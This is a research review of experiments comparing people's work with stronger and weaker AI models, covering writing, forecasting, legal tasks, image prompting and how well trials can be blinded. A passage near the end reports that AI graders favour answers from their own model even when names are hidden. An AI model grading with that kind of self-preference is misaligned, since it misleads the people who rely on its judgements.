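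Including the control group can greatly change the estimated trend in grades. With the control group, who worked without AI, placed at month zero, grades on non-agentic tasks rise by a highly significant 0.032 points a month. Among AI users alone, grades don't rise with training compute. Access to a model raised grades on these tasks by 0.82 points. If the typical model came out two years after ChatGPT, that gain averages 0.034 points a month over the 24 months. The access effect could therefore produce the entire rise even if newer models were no better than older ones.

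The slope on compute avoids this problem because it covers only AI users, but it is too imprecise to show much. A tenfold increase in compute cut time by an estimated 5.9% (p ≈ 0.31), with a 95% confidence interval from 16% faster to 6% slower. This was probably also the main test in the original plan. The registry number in the 2025 paper belongs to the translation trial, but in May 2025 Merali registered a study that closely resembles the later one, with 16 models and 250 people in five professions. That registration lists the effect of compute on productivity as the main analysis and doesn't mention release dates or a group without AI.

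### Compute or better algorithms

Models improve because developers use more compute and because they find better ways to use it. Merali attributes 56% of the yearly time saving to compute and 44% to algorithms. The calculation has three steps, all in logarithms of time:

- The release-date slope is 0.0069 a month, or 0.083 a year.
- Training compute grew about sixfold a year, which is 0.79 of a tenfold increase. Multiplying 0.79 by the compute slope of 0.0608 gives 0.048 a year.
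- Subtracting 0.048 from 0.083 leaves 0.035, which Merali attributes to algorithms.

These numbers give a split of 58% to 42%, the same as in the paper's discussion section. The split in the abstract is 56% to 44%, but the difference is trivial compared with the uncertainty. Even if the yearly total were exactly right, compute's share could be anywhere from about −50% to about 170% within the confidence interval for the compute slope.

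The subtraction also combines slopes from different groups of people. Only the first slope includes the control group, so any access effect in it remains after the subtraction and is counted as algorithmic progress. Conversely, if models with more compute also had better algorithms, the compute slope includes some of the algorithms' effect. The usual remedy is a regression that includes both release date and compute. Merali says the paper will run one but reports no results from it. With only 13 models, the regression might not have separated the two effects anyway.

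### From 8% a year to 20% growth

Merali uses the results to forecast that AI will raise US productivity by about 20% over ten years. The method comes from a well-known pessimistic forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu, whose inputs multiply to 0.7%. It multiplies the share of tasks exposed to AI by labour's share of their cost and by the average saving on each task:

19.9% × 57% × 175.1% ≈ 20%

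The 175.1% figure combines the trial's two main findings. Merali starts with the 81% rise in earnings per minute, which makes workers 1.813 times as productive with AI, and then assumes that the time per task falls by 8% a year for five years, to the middle of the decade. Dividing 1.813 by 0.92⁵ gives 2.751, an improvement of 175.1%.

The last number in the multiplication is in the wrong units. The formula needs the proportion of cost saved, which can't exceed 100%. Workers who are 2.751 times as productive need 36% of the time they did before, so they save 64%, and the forecast drops to 7.2%. An economist could defend about 12%, but not 20%, by assuming that total spending on these tasks stays the same as they get cheaper.

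The forecast also depends on how many of the exposed tasks are worth doing with AI. Acemoglu put this at 4.6% of all tasks, a figure *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) also cites. Merali uses the full 19.9%, because Acemoglu's figure relied on a study of computer vision, where businesses may have to buy cameras. Running the models for all 300 translators in the first experiment cost less than a dollar. This is a good argument that using a model costs little, but businesses also have to fit AI into their work and check its output.

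| Change to the calculation | Ten-year productivity gain |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Start from the unadjusted 50% rise in earnings per minute | 14% |
| Use the proportion of cost saved | 7.2% |
| Count only the 4.6% of tasks | 4.6% |
| All three changes | 1.5% |

All of these versions keep the 8% yearly improvement, which is the least certain input because it depends partly on the control group. Some of Merali's other choices are cautious. The forecast uses the middle of the decade, which gives a smaller productivity boost than the end, when the same assumptions give one of over 300%. Participants also had only a chatbot, and the tested models are now old.

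Merali had used a similar formula to forecast 6.9% after the translation trial. The forecast assumed that developers would train models with 10³⁰ operations by 2030, about 100,000 times as many as for the largest models in the trial. Among the models tested, the number of training operations varied by a factor of just over 100.

### Better models, same grades

The most surprising result of the second experiment is that stronger models produced better work alone, but people's work was about equally good whichever model they used. For the non-agentic tasks, Merali also had graders mark 109 answers that 11 models had produced without human help. Their grades rose by 0.51 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged more than 6 out of 7. People averaged about 4.35 with AI, whichever model they used, and 3.52 without it. Models' unaided work has improved on other professional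 tasks too. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark covering 44 occupations, found roughly linear improvement over time.

People with a model did better than the model alone below around 5 × 10²⁴ operations, and worse above that. Merali concludes that people can improve only drafts that are slightly better than their own work, and that they bring the best drafts down towards their own level.

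The line for assisted work may not be quite as flat as it looks. Its slope is −0.03 points per tenfold increase in compute, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.33 to 0.27. The interval excludes the slope of 0.51 for models alone, but it just includes the 0.25 that Merali found among translators. Better models may therefore have improved assisted work about half as fast as the work they did alone. The slopes for assisted work and for models alone differ by about two and a half times the standard error of the difference, so some of the models' improvement does seem not to have carried over to assisted work.

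Merali's explanation assumes that participants had an excellent draft and made it worse, but they may never have had one. The graders marked what a model produced when it was given the task directly, whereas participants wrote their own requests and could have left out half the instructions. Participants were also unlikely to make a good draft worse on purpose, because anyone with a draft worth 6 points could have doubled their pay and finished sooner by submitting it unchanged. The bonus gave people no reason to improve a 5 to a 7, which could explain a shortage of top grades but not an average below 5.

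Participants may also have used better models to save effort. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which workers divide limited effort between doing each project well and taking on more projects. When the AI improves, workers who judge it correctly spend less effort on each project and complete more of them. Workers who overrate it cut their effort too far, and over some range a better AI lowers their total output. Merali's participants had a similar choice, since they could finish early and do something else. The theory fits flat grades, but it also predicts that people with better models finish sooner, for which the evidence among AI users is weak.

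Inexperience is another possible explanation. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), users benefit immediately when a model improves at tasks they already give it, but they miss improvements on other tasks until they learn where it has become reliable. Merali's participants had one practice attempt. The experiment's website monitored how they used the models, so comparing the models' drafts with the final submissions could distinguish between these explanations.

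Other studies have found people doing worse with a strong AI than the AI does alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, in which the combination of a person and an AI did worse on average than the better of the two. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), combinations gained 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better and lost 0.54 relative to the AI when the AI was better. It also cites a trial in which physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. This makes Merali's crossing lines more believable, but it doesn't show that people make good answers worse, because the physicians' own questions may not have drawn equally good answers from GPT-4.

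*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) also found a smaller gap between users than between the models they used, but here the weaker model did not lower people's scores. The study analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Working alone, GPT-4o scored 71%, Llama 39% and the people 55.5%. GPT-4o raised people's scores by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16, with overlapping uncertainty ranges, so the 32-point gap between the models shrank to about 8 points between their users.

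People with GPT-4o also beat GPT-4o alone, and they changed a right answer to a wrong one less often than people with Llama did (8.6% vs 12.3% of the time). The gap can shrink simply because people already know many of the answers the weaker model gets wrong. Multiple-choice questions may also suit human judgement unusually well, since people only have to recognise a good answer and can't make a draft worse by editing it.

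A flat result can also come from a ceiling effect. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, studied 297 software developers who lost access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. The share of their proposed code changes that were merged into a project within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher when they had the model, a statistically insignificant difference. But that share was already above 90%, so it had little room to rise. Merali's grades had plenty of room to rise above 4.35, since the models' own answers scored higher than that.

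In a smaller experiment, *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), people did produce better work with help from better models. The study assigned 162 people to one of six models, three from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 to GPT-5) and three from Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4). Participants wrote a message applying for a sales job, invented funny acronyms and described a picture for an image generator to copy. Each step up in model tier raised the quality of their work by 0.44 standard deviations (p = 0.0006). The improvement came from the messages and acronyms. Scores barely differed for the pictures, which the same image generator drew for everyone.

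The researchers also led some participants to think their model was better or worse than it was. This had no significant effect on quality (0.14 standard deviations, p = 0.28), which is mildly reassuring for experiments with graded models in which participants can guess how good their model is. But with 162 participants, the confidence interval extends to about 0.4 standard deviations, nearly as large as the effect of the model itself.

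Morabito and colleagues gave participants different incentives from Merali's. They paid $10 for the best entry in each task, so participants always had a reason to improve, and they required at least five minutes of interaction, which reduced the benefit of rushing. In the message task, participants mostly submitted text very close to the model's own. If people pass on a model's draft almost unchanged, a better model will produce better submissions.

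The scoring is a weak point because GPT-5 marked the work, including messages people had written with GPT-5, and its marks correlated only weakly with those of human raters (about 0.3). The human raters agreed with each other no better. A future experiment of this kind could test the role of incentives directly by giving everyone Merali's tasks and randomly offering each person either a bonus for reaching 5 points or a prize for the best entry.

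## Writing, forecasting and legal work with a stronger or weaker model

In an experiment with 13 models, an oddity in any one of them has little influence on the slope. But with only two models, if the stronger one also writes longer answers or comes with different instructions, the difference between the arms includes those effects too. These differences are *bundled*, meaning each participant gets all of them or none, so the results can't show how much each one matters.

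The models compared in trials of writing, forecasting and legal work range from pairs that differ mainly in one step of training to pairs of commercial products with little in common. Researchers ran most of these trials between 2022 and 2024 with models that developers have since replaced, so the effect sizes are out of date, but the designs are still instructive.

### Essay writers with a tuned or an untuned model

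Language models start out as *base models*, which have only learned to continue a text. Developers then usually tune them on human feedback so that they follow instructions and produce answers that people rate highly. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, gave writers a model of each kind to test whether AI help makes different people's essays more alike.

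The researchers hired 38 freelancers to write opinion essays of about 300 words on ten topics, such as whether schools should teach mindfulness. In each session, a writer produced three essays on different topics, one alone, one with the base model GPT-3 and one with the tuned model InstructGPT (text-davinci-003). When using either model, writers could press Tab to see five possible continuations. The researchers collected 100 essays for each condition, reduced each essay to its key points and scored how much these overlapped with other essays on the same topic, on a scale from 0 to 1.

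The average overlap was 0.154 for essays written alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. The InstructGPT essays were significantly more alike than those in either of the other groups, while the GPT-3 essays did not differ significantly from those written alone. On one measure, 94% of the key points were unique in essays written alone, 93% with GPT-3 and 88% with InstructGPT.

Essays written with InstructGPT were more alike because of the text the model supplied. Writers accepted about 70% of suggestions from both models, and GPT-3 contributed slightly more of the final text (36% against 32%). But InstructGPT's five continuations resembled each other much more than GPT-3's did, with an average similarity of 0.20 against 0.11. The parts that people typed themselves were about equally varied whichever model they had. Without the GPT-3 arm, the obvious conclusion would have been that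 essays converge whenever people accept suggestions from a machine.

GPT-3 may have had some effect on similarity, even though it had no significant one. Padmakumar and He report four measures of similarity, and GPT-3's effect on them ranges from slightly negative to about a third of InstructGPT's. AI help in general may therefore have made the essays a little more alike, but most of InstructGPT's effect depended on the model.

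Tuning is the most likely reason, and earlier research had also found that tuning on human feedback makes a model's output less varied. But tuning was not the only difference between the two models, because OpenAI built text-davinci-003 on a newer base model than the GPT-3 in the trial.

InstructGPT was the stronger model by the standards of the time and usually beat GPT-3 on benchmarks, but essays written with it were less diverse than those written with GPT-3. A small check of ten essays per condition found no clear difference in quality, so measuring only quality would have suggested that the choice of model hardly mattered.

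### The best model alone and the best assistant

Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, used three OpenAI models and Jurassic-1 Jumbo from AI21 Labs. One OpenAI model was large and tuned, one was much smaller and tuned, and one was large and untuned. Comparing the two tuned OpenAI models shows the effect of size, and comparing the two large ones shows the effect of tuning. Their framework, HALIE, covers five tasks and 1,015 recorded sessions.

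The researchers saw the same loss of variety in the conversation task as in the essays. When they sampled five replies to "I have a cat", the large tuned model produced a question asking for the cat's name all five times. The large untuned model gave five different replies, although one ("This sentence is false.") was unrelated to the prompt.

For three of the other tasks, the results were as follows:

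| Model | Quiz answers correct, person with model | Crossword letters correct, person with model | Summaries consistent with the article, model alone | Average edits to each summary, in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, tuned | 69% | 63% | 65% | 12.4 |
| Small, tuned | 52% | 47% | 89% | 16.3 |
| Large, untuned | 48% | 55% | 57% | 14.2 |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | 54% | 56% | 56% | 15.1 |

In the quiz, tuning raised scores by 21 percentage points and size raised them by 17. People did slightly worse with the large untuned model than with the small tuned one. A trial that compared only the two tuned models would have shown an improvement from size, and a reader might have assumed that any large model would produce it.

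Summarization is the clearest case in which the model that looked best alone was not the best for people to work with. Outside raters judged the small tuned model's summaries the most relevant and the most consistent with the article. But the 39 people assigned to improve the summaries changed that model's the most and found the large tuned model more helpful. The small model tended to copy long passages from the article, which keeps a summary accurate but probably leaves an editor with more to rewrite.

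Lee and colleagues also found reversals in the quiz, which 342 people took. On questions about nutrition, the small tuned model scored worst alone, but people who used it tied for the best score. On US foreign policy, the large untuned model scored best alone and Jumbo scored worst, yet people did better with Jumbo. This evidence is limited because each subject had only six questions, so one question moves a model's solo score by 17 points. Lee and colleagues also say that such cases were in the minority.

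People's ratings of the models did not reliably match how much the models helped them. In the crossword task, which had 350 participants, people rated the large tuned model the most helpful on every puzzle, but it led to significantly more accurate answers on only one of the five. On another puzzle, people did worse with the two tuned models than with the untuned ones. Lee and colleagues suspect that the tuned models' fluent, confident mistakes were easy to believe. A company that let its staff try two models and kept the more popular one could make the wrong choice for the same reason.

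Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, ran a larger quiz with newer models. They recruited 650 people for the main study and randomly gave them either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. Both appeared on screen as "AI Chatbot", so people didn't know which they had. Riedl and Weidmann used data from this project for their analysis, in which the gap between the models shrank once people used them.

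Chang and colleagues' figures show how much that shrinkage depends on the way people work. GPT-4o led by 25 percentage points when the models answered alone in free text, by 9 points among people who could consult the chatbot immediately, and by 5 points among those who first had to commit to an answer of their own. An office that tells staff to think before they ask the chatbot may therefore gain less from an upgrade than one that doesn't, though it may also start from a better position.

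The gap narrowed for two reasons. On mathematics, people with GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone, partly because they typed in incomplete versions of the questions, although in Riedl and Weidmann's analysis they did better than the model on average across all subjects. Llama made more errors than GPT-4o, and people using it sometimes spotted the errors in its reasoning. Riedl and Weidmann also found that people did better with the model than alone even on questions it could not solve by itself, so they weren't just copying its answers.

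Chang and colleagues could not predict users' results well from the models' solo scores. The correlation between a model's accuracy on a question and the accuracy of people using that model was only about 0.45. They estimate it would have been around 0.9 if people using the model had answered just as the model does alone. A developer therefore can't reliably estimate how much more a stronger model will improve users' results by subtracting one model's benchmark score from another's.

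### A forecasting assistant with orders not to forecast

The writers and quiz-takers had different models but the same task and screen. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports a forecasting trial from November 2023 in which the models also had different instructions. Participants forecast six numbers for December, including the dollar's exchange rate against the rouble and the number of commercial flights in operation worldwide. The researchers recruited 1,152 people online and analysed the 991 who passed an attention check and used their chatbot at least once.

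Two groups had GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier. The researchers instructed one group's model to reason like a *superforecaster*, a person with an exceptional record of predictions. They instructed the other group's model to be overconfident and to neglect base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. The comparison group had text-davinci-003, which had been the stronger model in the essay trial months before. The model's instructions included the sentence "You do not provide forecasts at all."

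People's average error was 24% lower with the superforecasting assistant than in the comparison group, and 28% lower with the deliberately flawed assistant. Both assistants used GPT-4 Turbo, and the difference between their two groups was not significant.

Schoenegger and colleagues had sensible reasons for not using a no-AI arm. People with nothing to click on might have rushed through the questions, which would have made the chatbots look better than they were. They also considered text-davinci-003 roughly as good as the chatbots that anyone could use for free. But they changed two things at once. If Y is a person's average error, the reduction they measured splits into two parts:

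Y(old, no forecasts) − Y(new, forecasts) = [Y(old, no forecasts) − Y(old, forecasts)] + [Y(old, forecasts) − Y(new, forecasts)]

The first bracket is the benefit of letting the old model give numbers, and the second is the increment from a better model. The trial measured only their sum, because nobody had the old model with permission to forecast. The first bracket could be zero, if the old model's numbers were useless, or it could be most of the total. (The superforecasting advice is a third difference, which the equation leaves out.)

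When the researchers asked the two versions of GPT-4 Turbo for forecasts directly, the flawed one was further from the truth on all six questions. It overestimated the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea by 471%, while the superforecasting version was 20% too high. Users of the flawed version nevertheless did as well overall as users of the other. Someone who has no idea how many aircraft are in the air may benefit from almost any number of roughly the right size, and an older model might have supplied one. Schoenegger and colleagues attribute their result to a combination of the newer model's reasoning and the fact that it would discuss numbers.

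One odd question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, complicates this reading. People seem to have confused computing power with Bitcoin's price. The question accounts for over a third of the comparison group's total error, and the flawed assistant happened to push people's answers up by several orders of magnitude, towards the truth. Without this question, the superforecasting assistant reduced errors by 41% and the flawed one by 29%, a significant difference. Good advice therefore seems to have helped more than bad advice, but even bad advice from GPT-4 Turbo gave roughly 70% of the benefit. Schoenegger and colleagues decided to exclude the question after seeing the data, so the result needs to be tested again with new questions.

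Two more arms would have separated the effects, one with the old model allowed to forecast and one with GPT-4 Turbo instructed not to. A small no-AI arm would also have helped. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out from their data that people forecast worse with chatbots than without them, although they think this is unlikely.

### Two legal products and no AI

Legal researchers first tested a model only against no AI. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz reported an early trial in which access to GPT-4 made law students much faster at legal work but improved its quality only slightly and inconsistently. Schwarcz then joined a second team, which tested two newer tools against each other and against no AI.

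*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of two AI tools held in October and November 2024. One was OpenAI's o1-preview, an early *reasoning model*, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The other was Vincent AI, a commercial product for lawyers that uses *retrieval*, meaning it looks up legal sources and bases its answers on them. The 127 students each completed two tasks with each tool and two with neither, according to *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* (Needham, 2025). The tasks included writing to a client, drafting a contract and analysing a complaint. Conditions rotated so that, for each task, about a third of the students used o1-preview, a third used Vincent AI and a third used neither.

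The fullest public summary of the effect sizes is in LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025):

| Compared with no AI | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, on the four tasks where it improved | 10% to 28% higher | 8% to 15% higher |
| Time, on five of the six tasks | 12% to 28% less | 14% to 37% less |
| Invented facts or sources, total count | 11 | 3 |

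Neither tool improved the quality of the contract. On three tasks, o1-preview also led to significantly better legal analysis.

The no-AI arm makes the trial much more informative than a comparison of only the two tools would have been. It shows that both tools helped, though not on the contract task, and that students with Vincent AI invented about as much material as students with no AI, while those with o1-preview invented more.

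The trial is less informative about the difference between the tools. By the formula used for the office trial, about 42 students per condition on each task gave it at least an 80% chance of detecting only differences of 0.6 standard deviations or more. One tool can improve significantly on no AI while the other doesn't, even if the two don't differ significantly from each other. The counts of inventions are also suggestive, but small. If the 14 inventions were independent and both tools were equally prone to them, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would occur about 6% of the time.

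The reported productivity gains, which the researchers defined as quality divided by minutes, also need care, partly because the students reported their own times. The working-paper version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* gives gains of 34% to 140% for o1-preview and 38% to 115% for Vincent AI, while the published article gives a range of 50% to 130%. If students with o1-preview had gained the full 28% in quality and saved the full 28% in time on the same task, productivity would have risen by only 78% (1.28 divided by 0.72). The larger figures probably come from a few very quick finishers, as with earnings per minute in Merali's experiment.

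According to its entry in the AEA RCT Registry, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), the trial was meant to measure the effect of *scaffolding*, the software that developers build around a model. The comparison has a serious flaw for that purpose because the two groups also used different models. Vincent AI ran on GPT-4o, and it differed from o1-preview in having a legal database, another interface and ready-made requests that the product supplied automatically. If students' analysis was deeper with o1-preview, the cause could be that model's reasoning, or Vincent AI's ready-made requests could have discouraged students from asking their own questions. If Vincent AI led to fewer fabrications, retrieval from its database is the natural explanation, but GPT-4o may have fabricated less than o1-preview on these tasks even without a database.

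A law firm choosing between the two subscriptions in late 2024 would have bought a whole bundle either way. Neither tool was better on every outcome, so the firm would still have had to decide how serious an invented case is compared with a shallower argument. The mixed results also make it hard to call either one the weaker model.

To measure what scaffolding adds, a researcher needs a group with plain GPT-4o. Comparing that group with the Vincent AI group would show the effect of the legal software, and comparing it with the o1-preview group would show the effect of a better model. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest that combining retrieval with a reasoning model could bring even larger improvements, perhaps more than the sum of the two. To test this, they would need a fifth group with o1-preview inside the legal software. With five conditions instead of three, the 127 students would supply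 only about 25 per condition on each task, and the smallest difference the trial could reliably detect would rise from 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations.

Schwarcz and colleagues also contrast the gains in quality they found with the earlier weak results for GPT-4. According to LawNext, they conclude that reasoning models differ from earlier ones in kind and not just in degree. This is a chained comparison between trials that used different tasks, so the registry entry classes any comparison with the earlier trial as exploratory. Giving GPT-4 to one group of students in the second trial would have allowed a direct comparison, and OpenAI still offered the model at the time.

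## What the weaker arm does not hold constant

Suppose researchers simplify the legal trial by giving one group GPT-4 and another o1-preview, both in the same chat window with no legal software. Only the model differs at the start, but other differences can develop as people use it. The two groups may write different requests and form different opinions of how good their assistant is.

### Longer prompts for a better model

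In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues measured how much prompt adaptation contributes to the gain from an upgrade. They studied image generators, which aren't language models but also take typed requests. In December 2023, they asked participants to reproduce one of 15 pictures as closely as possible, randomly assigning each person OpenAI's DALL-E 2 or its successor, DALL-E 3, without saying which. In mid-2025, they ran a similar experiment in which new participants designed logos for imaginary organizations.

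Participants had up to 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts, and the best fifth earned an $8 bonus on top of the $4 base pay. The two experiments cover 3,750 people and nearly 37,000 prompts. For the copying task, software scored how closely each image resembled its target. The logos had no target, so another AI model compared pairs of designs, and the researchers turned the nearly 21 million results into a strength score.

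People with DALL-E 3 did better at both tasks. They also wrote prompts about 24% longer, and they were more likely to refine their previous prompt than to start again. To find out whether this helped, Jahani and colleagues replayed one group's prompts on the other group's model. If Q is average quality, the gain from the upgrade splits into two parts:

Q(new model, new prompts) − Q(old model, old prompts) = [Q(new model, old prompts) − Q(old model, old prompts)] + [Q(new model, new prompts) − Q(new model, old prompts)]

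The "old prompts" are those people wrote while using DALL-E 2. The first bracket is the gain from giving those prompts to DALL-E 3, and the second is the further gain from the prompts people wrote while using DALL-E 3.

| | Copying a picture | Designing a logo |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain | 0.0164 | 0.8075 |
| Model part | 0.0084 (51%) | 0.748 (93%) |
| Adaptation part | 0.0079 (48%) | 0.0577 (7%) |
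| Total gain in standard deviations | 0.19 | 0.57 |

The parts don't add up exactly because each figure comes from a separate regression. For the copying task, "half" is a rough estimate of the adaptation part, since its p-value of 0.024 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 90% of the total gain. For the logos, the adaptation part isn't statistically significant.

Jahani and colleagues attribute the contrast to the type of task, since precise instructions help more when there is a fixed target than when the brief is open-ended. That's plausible, but the percentages exaggerate the contrast. Adaptation added about 0.09 standard deviations on the copying task and 0.04 on the logos, while the model itself added 0.10 and 0.53. Adaptation's share was small for the logos mostly because DALL-E 3 was so much better at making them. This comparison is also rough, because the two tasks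 were scored differently.

The split also depends on whether the calculation changes the prompts or the model first. DALL-E 2 did not produce significantly better images from the DALL-E 3 group's prompts than from its own group's. If the prompts change first, prompt adaptation therefore contributes roughly nothing and the model contributes nearly all of the gain. The finding is best read as describing users who get the new model but keep writing prompts as they did for the old one. They would get about half of the gain when copying a picture and nearly all of it when designing a logo.

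Adaptation can also reduce the gain from an upgrade. Jahani and colleagues describe quality with the formula Q = 1 − e^(−θsx), where θ is the model's capability, s is the user's skill and x is the effort put into prompts. Each unit of effort carries a penalty k, and people who maximize Q − kx choose x = ln(θs/k) ÷ (θs). By this formula, a small improvement in the model leads people to put in more effort if they were getting less than about 63% of the maximum quality, and less effort if they were getting more than that.

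Suppose s is 1, k is 0.1 and an upgrade raises θ from 0.5 to 0.8. Quality rises from 0.800 to 0.875, but it would have reached 0.924 if people had kept up their old effort. The model part is +0.124 and the adaptation part is −0.049. Participants in the experiments wrote more with the better model, perhaps because of the bonus. Office workers on a fixed salary might put in less effort, as in Qi and Wang's theory of workers with limited effort.

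### Habits from another model

If staff learn to use a new model better, that benefit is part of what their employer gets from the upgrade. The trial mismeasures the upgrade's effect when it ends before staff have adapted, or when their habits suit a different model.

Suppose half of the 3-minute increment in the office trial depends on employees writing better requests. A trial that ends before they learn to do so will measure an increment of only 1.5 minutes, and will need about 2,800 people per arm to detect it reliably, four times as many as for the full 3 minutes. The image experiments were also short, but participants had at least ten tries and could judge each result at a glance. An employee who writes one market report gets less practice and may not know which change to the request improved the report. If employees instead made less effort once the novelty wore off, the short trial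 would overstate the lasting increment.

Employees who have spent a year with the old model will know how to use it if they're assigned to it. If they're assigned to the new one, they may give it the same modest requests, which makes the new model's advantage look too small. Employees who already use the new model at home may be used to handing it a whole report. If they try this with the old model, they may get a poor draft and lose time, which makes the new model's advantage look too large.

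Switching models can also disrupt people's habits. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined chat logs from 246 people who had used GPT-3.5 and then tried GPT-4, and suggests that a new model may prompt people to explore again. These people chose to switch and presumably knew that the model was new. Participants in a blinded trial may explore less because they don't know whether their model is new.

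A practice period gives both groups time to adapt. Researchers can also ask people which model they normally use and randomize separately within each group of users, so that both arms start with the same mix of habits. Replaying prompts on another model is harder with a chatbot than with DALL-E, which in these experiments treated every prompt independently. An employee's second message usually responds to the model's first answer, so it may make no sense after a different model's answer. Researchers can replay just the opening requests, but that misses anything people learned about following up or editing a draft.

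Software between the user and the model can also interfere with adaptation. In both experiments, a third group used DALL-E 3 with its default setting, in which GPT-4 rewrote each prompt without the user's knowledge. In the copying task, the rewriting cut the gain over DALL-E 2 by 58%, from 0.0164 to 0.0069. GPT-4 often added details or changed wording in ways that didn't suit the target picture. The rewriting made no significant difference to the logos. A trial that used only the default setting would have understated the model's benefit for copying by more than half.

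### Whether people can tell the models apart

The effects of belief cancel out of the increment as long as people can't tell which model they have. A direct test would give people one of two models under a neutral name and ask them to guess which it was. The best available evidence is less direct and comes from software that identifies models or from people who rated a model without having to name it.

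In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five chatbots wrote a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The patterns it used persisted even when another model rewrote, translated or summarized the text.

Without special training, language models can identify which developer's model wrote a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, showed models a single text at a time. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right developer for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but their accuracy was at most 35% for texts from eight other developers. The texts clearly contain clues, but an office worker may not notice them. It may also be harder to tell a developer's old model from its new one than to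 tell two developers apart.

These clues matter more directly when an AI grades the work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared medical answers and found that AI graders favoured those from their own model even with the names hidden. Revealing the names reduced this bias by only about 8%. Removing the names from employees' reports may therefore blind a human grader but not an AI one, especially if the employees submit the model's text almost unchanged.

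People can overlook differences between models even when those differences cost them money. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a marketplace the company set up in December 2025, in which AI agents traded 69 employees' belongings on their behalf. The company ran four versions at once. In two of them, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model, or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as their agent. The employees didn't know that the models varied.

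People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. Opus also sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. But people rated the fairness of the deals almost identically, at 4.05 with Opus and 4.06 with Haiku on a seven-point scale. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results.

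This evidence is weaker than it looks. A split of 17 to 11 is compatible with indifference, but also with about three-quarters of people preferring Opus. On the fairness scale, 4 was the midpoint between unfair to one party and unfair to the other. If the two ends stood for buyer and seller, an agent that sold at high prices and bought at low ones would push the ratings in opposite directions, and they could still average 4. The employees also took no part in the negotiations, so they had few of the clues people get from working with a chatbot.

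Morabito and colleagues tested beliefs among people who did work with the model. Participants first saw a page with a model's name, release year and ability scores, but many then got a weaker or stronger model from the same family. Before they started, those whose page oversold the model they got rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, while those whose page undersold it gave 4.79. The gap narrowed over three tasks but didn't close. Since the oversold models were worse on average, this suggests that many participants didn't realize the page was wrong.

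When inventing acronyms, people with oversold models also sent more and shorter messages than the other group, and their submissions were about twice as similar to the model's own wording. Morabito and colleagues attribute these differences to the labels. But the oversold models were mostly the weaker ones, so people may have sent more messages because the answers were poor. Comparing people who had the same model but different labels would separate these explanations.

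People notice a model's manner. Surge AI, a company that collects human judgements for AI developers, had 490 people compare GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5 in 850 conversations, mostly about personal matters. The evaluators saw the models labelled only as A and B. They found GPT-4o warmer and more casual, with more emoji and flattery, while GPT-5 was more formal and tended to end with an offer of further help. A regular ChatGPT user might recognize either model from these traits, but Surge AI didn't ask the evaluators to guess which was which.

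Anyone who assumed that the model they preferred was the newer one would often have been wrong. The evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in eight if people liked both equally. Scale AI also found that users consistently ranked the reasoning version of GPT-5 well below other models. A participant's guess may therefore reflect the model's personality more than its ability.

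### Hiding the clues

The simplest precaution is to hide the models' names. In a trial reported in *CNS-Obsidian* (2025), neurosurgery staff used an interface that randomly assigned each conversation to either a specialist model or GPT-4o, without showing which. Randomizing by conversation yields more comparisons from each clinician but also gives them repeated chances to notice how the models differ.

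A model may also give its own name. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) asked anonymous models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, who they were. It traced 64 private models to ten providers this way and could not trace 14 others. Chatbot Arena discards votes when a model reveals its identity. In a trial, discarding people for this reason could unbalance the arms, because one model may reveal its identity more often and the people who ask may be unusually curious. It's safer to keep everyone in the main analysis and instruct both models not to identify themselves.

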